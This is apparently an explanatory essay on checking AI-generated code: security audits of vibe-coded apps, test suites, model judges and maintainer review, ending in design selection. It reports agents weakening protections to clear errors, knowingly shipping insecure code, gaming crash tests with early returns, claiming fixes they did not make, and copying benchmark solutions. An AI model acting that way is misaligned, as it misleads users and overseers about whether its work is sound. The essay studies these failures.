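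Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, though the researchers called it "essentially flat". The share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (a project's store of code).

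Hmm.

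## Judging a program by running it, and what running does not show

Somebody can run a change even when nobody has time to read it, and running it is the better way to find many faults. A member who opens a tennis club's booking page on her phone will see straight away that the calendar runs off the edge of the screen. She will also notice if the confirmation email never arrives, while a programmer could read the code for an hour and miss both faults.

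Running a program works best when the tester already knows the right answer. Martin, who has stopped reading code, gives the example of a service that reports live American football scores. He would compare its scores with the games and check that it responds in less than 200 milliseconds. He would also check whether any passwords or access keys had leaked into the logs. Knowing the correct scores would not lead a tester to make that last check, and Martin had reviewed code by hand for years.

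Running a program often shows that something is wrong without showing why. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building a code-analysis tool that within minutes seemed ready to demonstrate. When its results didn't display properly, they asked the AI assistant to fix the problem. Each attempt added hundreds of lines, including new error handlers and debugging panels, but left the fault in place. They eventually read the code and found a simple mismatch between its browser code and its server code.

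### What use leaves hidden

The extra code in that project didn't show on the screen, but it made every later change harder. Running a program also doesn't show how it stores passwords, because logging in works the same whether they are scrambled or kept in plain text. Timing bugs, like the double booking that affects one booking in 10,000, rarely appear when only one person is testing the program.

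Rare inputs cause trouble too. Suppose the booking page builds its database commands by pasting in whatever the member types. This works until a Mrs O'Brien joins, because the database treats the apostrophe in her name as the end of the text. The error looks minor, but the same flaw could let an attacker run database commands by typing them in as part of a name, an attack called SQL injection.

Some faults never produce a wrong output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked an agent to write the password check for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in such cases. Every login still gave the right result, but an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the responses.

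That task was one of 186 feature requests from real projects, each with separate tests for whether the feature worked and whether it was secure. The agent that produced the most working features, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working solution for 57% of the requests, but one that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions would therefore have passed a demonstration despite being insecure. The models date from 2025, and the researchers chose features that human programmers had once got wrong, so insecure solutions are probably less common in ordinary code. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid raised the 11.8% only to 15.1%.

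### Two accounts and one record

Suppose the club's treasurer demonstrates the booking page to the committee. She signs in, books a court, cancels it and books another. She then opens the page for her booking, which has an address ending in `/bookings/318` and shows her name, phone number and payment details. Everything works, and the committee approves it.

To find out whether other members can see it, a tester needs two accounts and one record. She signs in as Anna, books a court and copies the address of the booking's page. Then she signs in as Ben in a different browser and opens the same address. If Anna's phone number appears, any member can read everyone's details by working through the numbers. The check takes a couple of minutes, and an agent can turn it into a test that runs after every change:

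```
def test_members_cannot_read_each_others_bookings():
    booking = anna.post("/bookings", json={"court": 2, "hour": 18}).json()
    address = f"/bookings/{booking['id']}"
    assert anna.get(address).status_code == 200
    assert ben.get(address).status_code == 404
```

Here `anna` and `ben` are two signed-in members, 200 is the web's code for success and 404 means "not found". The test includes the line for Anna because a program that showed bookings to nobody would pass the line for Ben. The test covers only viewing bookings. The club also needs to try changing and deleting Anna's booking from Ben's account, and to repeat all three checks for members' profiles and payments.

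Testing whether one member can see another's bookings takes no programming, but someone who has never heard of access control (the rules about who may see or change what) has little reason to try it. She tests with her own account, and the menu lists only her own bookings, so the program already appears to keep members' bookings separate. To doubt that, she has to know that a browser can request any address, even one that isn't in the menu, and that the server must check each request.

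### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited, more than any other kind of weakness. They searched GitHub for traces left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not real applications, then kept only projects in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. That left 9,041, of which 984 were web applications anyone could visit, and they picked 200 of these at random.

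Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped faults AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an outsider could reach each weak spot and tried harmless probes on the live sites, cutting the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each of these and kept 1,186 as vulnerabilities, meaning faults an attacker could exploit. Two outside security researchers separately audited 20 applications and found nothing the process had missed.

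Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The study had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it doesn't show that vibe coding produces worse security than ordinary programming. It also doesn't show how many owners had read their code, because the researchers selected applications based on who wrote the code.

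Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to eight failure modes:

| Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request didn't mention | 658 (55.5%) |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes something fit only for a demonstration, such as fake encryption | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others | 110 (9.3%) |
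| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a necessary step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations | Code marked as temporary goes live | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code relies on a function or property that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The request itself asks for something unsafe | 9 (0.8%) |

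Running the right tests would have exposed some of these faults. One application let people log in with only their email address, with a note in the code to add the password check later. Testing it with the correct password would not have revealed the fault, but trying a wrong one would have done so in seconds. In another, the agent had added a key check to a new group of web addresses but left 11 older ones open, so a tester who tried only the new ones would have missed the gap. A third application called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling let it keep running without effective encryption, which a tester could not have discovered by clicking through the application.

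To see whether better prompts and tools would help, the researchers took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran eight setups three times each on every vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. Each setup changed one thing about the baseline, a short prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle model of that generation.

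| Setup | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

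Adding a few words to say that the code was for production more than halved the rate. Deng and colleagues think the detailed prompt did badly because the agent followed its instructions literally and used less of its own judgment about security. They checked only whether the original fault returned, so an agent could avoid it and still introduce a different one. In about a fifth of the runs where the fault came back, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or a warning that someone who never reads code could still read.

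### Whether people notice that working code is insecure

The best-known experiment on this question, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 could not. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. One participant with the assistant wrote tests for a function that signs messages, saw the tests pass, and submitted an insecure answer.

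Two newer experiments with larger or more professional groups didn't find that AI made security worse. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, build a small website with user accounts. The average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. These differences weren't statistically significant. Developers with more programming experience scored somewhat higher, but those with security experience didn't. About 95% of the working websites, whether or not they were built with AI, were open to an attack in which another site sends requests in a signed-in user's name.

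Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) repeated the question about confidence in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI, and told them that security would count. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the programs was fully secure. In the task of connecting safely to a server, for example, nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, and the connection works without that check. Only four developers said they hadn't solved the server task securely, and seven said so about the other task. Copilot made no significant difference to these answers.

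The newer evidence suggests that people who have just watched a program work tend to believe it is secure, whoever wrote it. This supports a broader version of Perry and colleagues' worry, but not their finding that an assistant makes code less secure. None of these participants used a current coding agent, which does far more of the work and leaves its user knowing less about the result.

### The case for checks in place of reading

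These are reasons not to trust a demonstration, but they don't mean that somebody should read every line. A reviewer has to notice a missing access check in every pull request, and has less time to do so when the review queue is twice its usual length. The test with Anna and Ben, once written, runs on every change for as long as the club keeps the page.

Advocates of this approach combine several safeguards. Scanners search the code for known patterns of weakness. A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, so a fault affects few people before the team withdraws the version. Monitoring records errors and delays in the live system. Martin also gives one of his reviewing models only the change, another the whole code base, and another only the specification. He admits that teams lose something when they stop reading code, because review was how people learned the code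 base and kept up with one another's work.

*The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* proposes a middle course. Its author works at Mergify, which sells software for merging changes automatically, and reports that the company's engineers each went from 1.3 pull requests a day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. A routine update to an outside package would merge unread if it passes its checks, and a tidying-up change would get a quick look. Reviewers would read closely only the changes that alter what the program does, affect parts that other code depends on, or would be hard to undo. This seems sensible, although someone still has to decide which group a change belongs to, and an agent's "tidying up" can remove a protection.

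The safeguards also work much better for some faults than for others. If a new version makes the calendar crash, monitoring shows a jump in errors and the team can restore the old version in minutes. But when Ben reads Anna's booking, the server records a fast, successful request like any other. A staged release would look healthy, and restoring the old version wouldn't make Anna's phone number private again. A trial stage that handles only a few thousand bookings can also miss rare faults such as the double booking.

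### Choosing the checks and reading their results

Someone who gives up reading code still has to decide which checks to request, which takes much of a good reviewer's knowledge. For the booking page, she needs to ask for a search for stored secrets and for tests with two accounts, many simultaneous bookings, and names with odd characters. The wording of the request also matters. Asking an agent to "review your changes" hardly helped in the Deng experiment. Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of their participants' chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It replaced an outdated or unspecified security protocol in 13 of 14 cases, but added the missing certificate check in only 42% of cases. In the other task, it never mentioned three of the protections that every program lacked.

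Scanners can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Waseem and colleagues ran a scanner over seven small prototypes, none longer than about 6,000 lines, and got 970 security issues, 801 of them rated high. They don't report checking how many were real. In the audit of live applications, 939 of the 2,125 candidate issues were not confirmed when checked, so nearly half of a long list of findings may be false alarms. A clean result can mislead too. Mousavi and colleagues tried a well-regarded scanner on the kinds of mistake the developers in their study made, and it failed to detect them. They found no scanner for the mistakes in the harder task.

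Passing tests deserve the same suspicion, even when the tests themselves are correct. The tasks that Zhao and colleagues used had on average 67 tests of whether the feature worked and between three and four of whether it was secure, so a program could pass nearly all of them and still be unsafe. The number of tests matters less than the situations they cover. To find out whether the club's tests cover access, somebody can have an agent delete the ownership check from a copy of the program and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they would not have caught a missing check.

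## Choosing among several generated programs: tests, model judges and experts

An agent can write one cancellation function for the tennis club, then seven more before a person finishes reading the first. The eight versions will differ because language models generate text partly at random, but the club needs only one that works.

Suppose each candidate program is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n are faulty is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and n = 8, that chance is 94%, but picking one of the eight at random still gives only a 30% chance of getting a correct program. The selector determines where the chance of getting a correct program falls between 30% and 94%.

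### What a weak judge adds

In the Kaufman experiment, programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Suppose 30% of the candidate programs are correct, and a reviewer who judges whole programs about as well picks at random among those she accepts. Each candidate has a 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.222 chance of being correct and accepted, and a 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.357 chance of being faulty and accepted. The chance that her pick is correct is therefore 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.357), or about 38%, compared with 30% if she had picked without reviewing.

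Generating more candidates doesn't help her. Of 800 programs, she would accept about 463, and 38% of those would be correct. A slightly better model would help more than she does, since a random pick from programs that are correct 40% of the time is more likely to be correct than a program she accepts.

Rejecting more incorrect candidates would make the reviewer's acceptance more reliable than accepting more correct ones would. Before anyone judges a candidate, the odds that it is correct are 3 to 7. She accepts 74% of correct candidates and 51% of incorrect ones, so her acceptance multiplies those odds by 74/51, or about 1.45. If she accepted every correct candidate, the multiplier would rise only to 1.96, but if she instead accepted only 5% of incorrect ones, it would rise to nearly 15.

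| Correct candidates accepted | Faulty candidates accepted | Chance that the chosen one is correct | Chance of accepting none of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 51% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 51% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| 74% | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| 37% | 5% | 76% | 28% |

The judge in the last row rejects nearly two-thirds of the good candidates. That would frustrate her colleagues if she were reviewing their pull requests, but it does much less harm when she needs only one of eight versions of the same function. If she rejects all eight, she can ask for eight more.

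### When all the candidates share a mistake

The 94% figure assumes that candidates are independent, but those from one model and one prompt rarely are. If a model always solves 30% of tasks and always fails the other 70%, each candidate has a 30% chance of being correct on a random task, but eight candidates are no better than one. In a milder case, the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is again 30%, but eight candidates include a correct one on only about 50% of tasks.

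Mistakes shared by all the candidate programs often come from the request itself. For example, a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers is ambiguous, but eight candidates will probably all keep one copy of each number. A user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would then have no correct program to choose.

Comparing candidates also works less well when they share a mistake. If one of the eight cancellation functions checks that the booking belongs to the member, anyone comparing them will see the extra line and may ask why the others lack it, but if all eight omit the check, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Similarly, running every candidate and keeping the most common answer works when their errors differ but fails when they coincide. Using different models or wording the request in several ways should make the mistakes less alike, though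 models trained on much of the same public code may still share some.

### Test suites as selectors

Tests are the obvious way to choose among generated programs. They take almost no effort to run, whether on eight candidates or eight hundred, and they usually give the same result each time. The best evidence of how good tests are comes from benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks for comparing models, because people have later audited some of them.

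SWE-bench Verified is one of the best-known coding benchmarks that use tests. Each task takes a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and it kept 500.

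OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the full benchmark.

The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that required details nobody had asked for. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool use the type hints in Python code. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, so a candidate that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before the tests check its diagrams. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one project fixed three separate faults in a mathematical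 function together, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

A flaw like this affects all candidates in the same way. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, it rejects all eight candidates, or all 64, and the person who ran them may conclude that the model can't do the task. When every candidate fails the same test, it makes sense to read the test before generating more candidates.

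The audit also found that models solved some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced the parameter in a particular release. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or repairs. Memorization matters less for the tennis club because its code is in no benchmark.

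### Tests that let faulty programs through

Because the auditors chose tasks that o3 often failed, they mostly found tests that reject good programs. Tests that accept bad programs make a task look easy, so the sample would rarely have included such tasks. Yet by the arithmetic above, accepting bad programs is the more damaging error.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, shows more of this error. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Both groups found overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions,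 and tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, then at least a tenth of the benchmark is broken tasks that the model passed. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or copying could explain others. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't count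 tasks that are solvable but have lax tests.

The weakest tests are easy to detect by submitting a function that does nothing. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tried this on the CoderEval benchmark before using it in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. An empty function passed all the tests on 9 of the 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0, passed on 17 more. Somebody choosing among eight candidate programs can add a ninth that does nothing. If it passes, the tests do little to separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

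A generated program can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) studied repairs to crashes in an operating system's kernel, its core program, which were tested by checking whether the crash still happened. Some agents made the code return early, before it reached the line that failed. Others overwrote a bad value with an acceptable one, so that the error went unreported, or stopped the crash but left related data inconsistent. Similarly, if the booking page crashed on a missing phone number, a "repair" could stop the crash by skipping any member without one, but those members' bookings would be lost.

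For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers compared 212 AI-written changes by hand with the human originals. In one case, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged and confidently reported having fixed the bug. The study concludes that a high pass rate does not guarantee correct code. Nearly all of a project's existing tests will pass on an unchanged program, because they passed before the attempted fix.

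### Model judges

A model judge can read code that has no tests. It can score one candidate, compare two or rank a whole list. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering, 27 of which dealt with generated code.

Crupi and colleagues measured how well eight models judge whether a single function is correct. Each model received a function and its description but could not run the code. The models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models, and the researchers compared each verdict with the test results. GPT-4-turbo did best. In Java it accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the faulty ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the faulty ones.

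If 30% of candidates are correct, as in the earlier calculation, those rates mean that the chosen program is correct 38% of the time in Java and 36% in Python. The programmers' results with assertions would give about the same figures. In both languages the judge does better than chance, but not by enough to justify generating eight programs.

The researchers then read a sample of the wrong verdicts from all eight models. In 37% of the misses, the judge had overlooked wrong behavior, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for. In 32% it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. In a third of the false alarms, the judge reported problems with statements that weren't in the function, or reported that something was missing when it was there. In another 19% it misinterpreted what a statement did.

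Another experiment in the same paper tested whether the correct verdicts came from understanding the code. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made two new versions of each. One contained a deliberately added bug, and the other behaved the same as the original but looked slightly different, for example with a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the harmlessly altered Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

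Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with seeded faults. Yet GPT-4-turbo had missed half of the naturally faulty Java functions. A seeded fault is usually one odd change in a sound program, whereas a model's own mistake tends to fit in with the code around it. Some of the correct rejections must also be luck, because the judge readily rejected altered code that was fine. A team that tests its model judge only on seeded faults will probably overestimate how well it detects natural ones.

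Model judges may also favor code that resembles their own. GPT-4-turbo favored its own functions over other models', but only negligibly. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which pass their tests, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions. Part of the difference may arise because the human-written set includes solutions to harder problems that the models couldn't solve.

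### Newer judges, and judges that run code

GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and later results are less uniform. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged short programs without running them, and their main error was rejecting correct code. Longer, more elaborate instructions made this worse. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs in two of the three collections, but it also rejected more correct ones. The paper treats this strictness as a defect, which it is when reviewing single pull requests. It may be an advantage when choosing one program out of eight, as the strict judge in the table shows, provided the judge accepts at least one correct candidate. It will accept none if it rejects programs for a feature that all the correct candidates share.

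Many researchers now ask model judges to compare programs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, which tests 26 models on pairs of programs, one good and one bad, that researchers have already verified. Such comparisons are suited to ranking candidates, but every pair in the benchmark contains a good program, and a real set of eight candidates may not. The order of the two programs and the length of an answer can sway a model judge, so a careful user runs each comparison in both orders and distrusts any verdict that changes.

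*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reviews other recent findings. Models that reason at length before answering judge code better than those that don't. The same judge can give different verdicts on repeated runs, and rewording its instructions can also change the verdict. One judge had to spot security patches written to deceive it, and was right only 55.4% of the time on average. The review also reports that judges that run code and judges that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

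The audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows what a judge can do when it can run code. OpenAI's agents could open the project's files, run the tests and study earlier attempts. They were judging tasks rather than programs, which is harder in some ways, and they reached broadly the same conclusions as the engineers. When the agents flagged a kind of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. However, a researcher checked the agents' summaries, and the agents were less likely than the engineers to notice that a task was broken in more than one way.

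In the kernel study, researchers compared agents' repairs of 79 bugs with the developers' own, and a model judge agreed with the researchers' judgments about 90% of the time. That is far better than GPT-4-turbo did on single functions, but the tasks are very different and 79 bugs is a small sample.

A judge's measured error rates also go out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines how a judge's errors depend on the version of the agent it is judging. A team that measured its judge on last year's programs can't assume the same error rates on this year's, which contain fewer obvious faults. When tests and judges disagree, the paper uses another model, which is given the maintainers' own repair and tests but not the outcome or any earlier verdict. This model is told to accept a candidate that fixes the problem as described and fails only on details the description never mentioned.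 It would therefore accept the diagram-drawing repair with the wrong function name. But this method needs a known good solution, which someone choosing among eight candidates for a new feature doesn't have.

### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers are responsible for its code and decide whether a change goes into it. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, has compared maintainers' decisions with test results.

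METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small first study, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's programs passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't do the main job correctly.

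For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one as they would in their normal work, except that METR asked them to overlook missing tests. They didn't know which changes were AI-written.

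The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI-written and human-written changes equally often, which is reasonable when they don't know who wrote each change.

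Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. It was 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Both estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length.

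Maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests because they didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it but added new bugs. Others fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere. The rest worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly moved, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was noticeably weaker at it than the Anthropic models.

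The newest of these models is a year old, and METR doesn't rule out that better instructions could fix much of this. The agents also had only one attempt, without reviewer feedback, whereas people usually revise their work several times before it is merged.

Other experts have found the same kinds of faults. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), a maintainer of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, read every AI-written repair that passed its tests and found many invalid. In some cases the agent had changed the right part of the code in the wrong way. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models build a program that works out family trees of species from their DNA. Developers who reviewed the code raised concerns that the correctness tests couldn't have revealed, especially about whether it was fit to run as a service for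 other people.

Better tests could catch the wrong fixes and breakages that the current tests miss, and a maintainer who finds one can write a test for it. Verbose code and ignored conventions are harder to test for, although formatting tools catch some of them. These problems matter only if somebody has to work on the code again.

### How far experts agree

The 68% baseline also shows that experts can disagree about whether a change is ready to merge. Somebody with the authority to merge had approved each of the 47 human changes, yet a current maintainer of the same project rejected about a third of them. Some of this disagreement comes from the setup, since the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, the tasks were old, and standards may have risen. The same maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so much of the disagreement concerns finishing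 touches.

METR had only one maintainer review each pull request, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree. The gap between tests and maintainers ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the gap there may be due as much to that reviewer as to the project.

Experts have been no more consistent in judging the tests themselves. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before it was included, but when six or more engineers looked again, using the models' failures as a guide, they found flaws in at least 82 of those tasks.

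Guidelines seem to help raters agree. Crupi and colleagues asked nine people to rate English summaries of code, with three people rating each summary, and gave them a description of what each score meant. Agreement on whether a summary covered what the code did was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether it was concise was just under 0.6 for both languages. In an older collection of ratings by 226 developers, agreement about coverage was only around 0.2. The raters and summaries also differed, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

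In a study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025, 78.9% had only one developer reviewing and finishing them, so projects usually don't find out whether their experts agree. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that projects merged 81.2% of the changes handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. We can't tell from these similar rates whether a second reviewer helps, because groups mostly worked on repairs and individuals on new features, and the study didn't track which merged changes later caused problems.

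### Where automatic selection is good enough

Tests seem to be usually right when they reject a program. METR had maintainers review some programs that failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged a rejected program on only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with wrongly rejected programs could be as high as 19%, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the tasks have flawed tests. METR also didn't choose the 27 tasks at random.

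Tests can also be adequate for deciding which of two systems is better. In the LLVM study, one agent produced 22% more test-passing repairs than another. After the maintainer rejected the invalid ones, its lead grew to 38%. Testing alone would have led to the same choice of agent, but it would have been a poor guide to how many of that agent's repairs were valid.

Selectors with different weaknesses can be used in sequence. Suppose a test suite accepts 95% of the correct candidates and 20% of the faulty ones. Passing it multiplies the original odds of 3 to 7 by 4.75, which gives a 67% chance that a surviving candidate is correct. If the weak reviewer from the start of this section then accepts the candidate, the odds rise by another factor of 1.45 and the chance reaches 75%. The 75% figure holds only if she is as likely to spot faults that the tests missed as any others. A reviewer may add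 a great deal by checking something the tests don't cover, such as who owns the booking, but adds nothing by checking the same inputs again.

In a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. About a quarter had no check in place for AI-assisted code.

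An expert at the end of such a sequence can pick a candidate that isn't right yet and finish it, which neither tests nor most model judges are set up to do. METR's staff estimated that the four test-passing programs in the earlier study each needed at least 15 minutes of work, and 26 on average. Those are rough guesses about a handful of programs. For someone prepared to spend that time, the best of eight candidates is the one that will take the least work to repair, so a short, clear program that fails one test may be a better choice than a sprawling one that passes them all.

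## Choosing among generated engineering designs

Unlike the eight cancellation functions, which differed mainly in whether they worked, forty generated brackets may all hold the motor. The engineer then has to choose between, say, a lighter bracket and one that is cheaper to make. No test can settle that choice until somebody decides how much each difference matters.

### How a generator produces many workable designs

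To generate a structural part, an engineer first marks the regions that must stay as they are, such as the rings around bolt holes, and those that must stay empty, such as the path of a cable. She then specifies the loads, the material and the manufacturing method. The software divides the remaining space into small cubes, calculates the stress in each, and repeatedly removes material where the stress is low. This is called topology optimization. In *Evolved Structures*, the NASA engineer McClelland (2024) writes that the engineer defines the requirements and objectives, and the software produces designs that comply with them.

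Topology optimization alone searches for one best shape. Generative design, as *Deep Generative Design* (2019) explains, runs it many times under different conditions and gives the designer the results to choose from. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) describes a project that produced more than 80 frame designs for a CubeSat, a small standardized satellite, by varying the material and manufacturing constraints. Other generators combine existing components. *AircraftVerse* (2023), for example, contains 27,714 generated aircraft designs, too many to inspect one by one, and gives performance figures for each.

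### Five drones and three criteria

Suppose a mountain rescue team wants a drone that hovers for a long time, carries a lot and costs little. It also has to fit through the 90 cm hatch of the team's vehicle. A generator returns five:

| Drone | Width | Hover time | Payload | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 cm | 30 minutes | 6 kg | $1,000 |
| B | 85 cm | 24 minutes | 10 kg | $1,200 |
| C | 85 cm | 22 minutes | 9 kg | $1,400 |
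| D | 110 cm | 31 minutes | 11 kg | $950 |
| E | 70 cm | 20 minutes | 7 kg | $600 |

The hatch is a hard constraint, so the team discards D however well it flies. Next, the team looks for drones that another drone beats on every criterion. B hovers longer than C, carries more and costs less, so the team discards C too. Engineers say that B dominates C. The designs that no other design dominates, here A, B and E, form the Pareto front.

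A team has to apply the hard constraint before comparing designs. D beats A, B and C on all three criteria but does not fit. If the team had compared the drones before measuring the hatch, it would have eliminated A, B and C in favor of D, then eliminated D, leaving only E.

So far the team has needed no preferences beyond its list of requirements. To choose among A, B and E, it has to decide what it is willing to give up. A common method is to score each drone on each criterion from 0 (the worst of those remaining) to 1 (the best), then take a weighted average. For example, B's hover time of 24 minutes is four-tenths of the way from E's 20 to A's 30, so B scores 0.4 on that criterion.

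| Weights | A | B | E |
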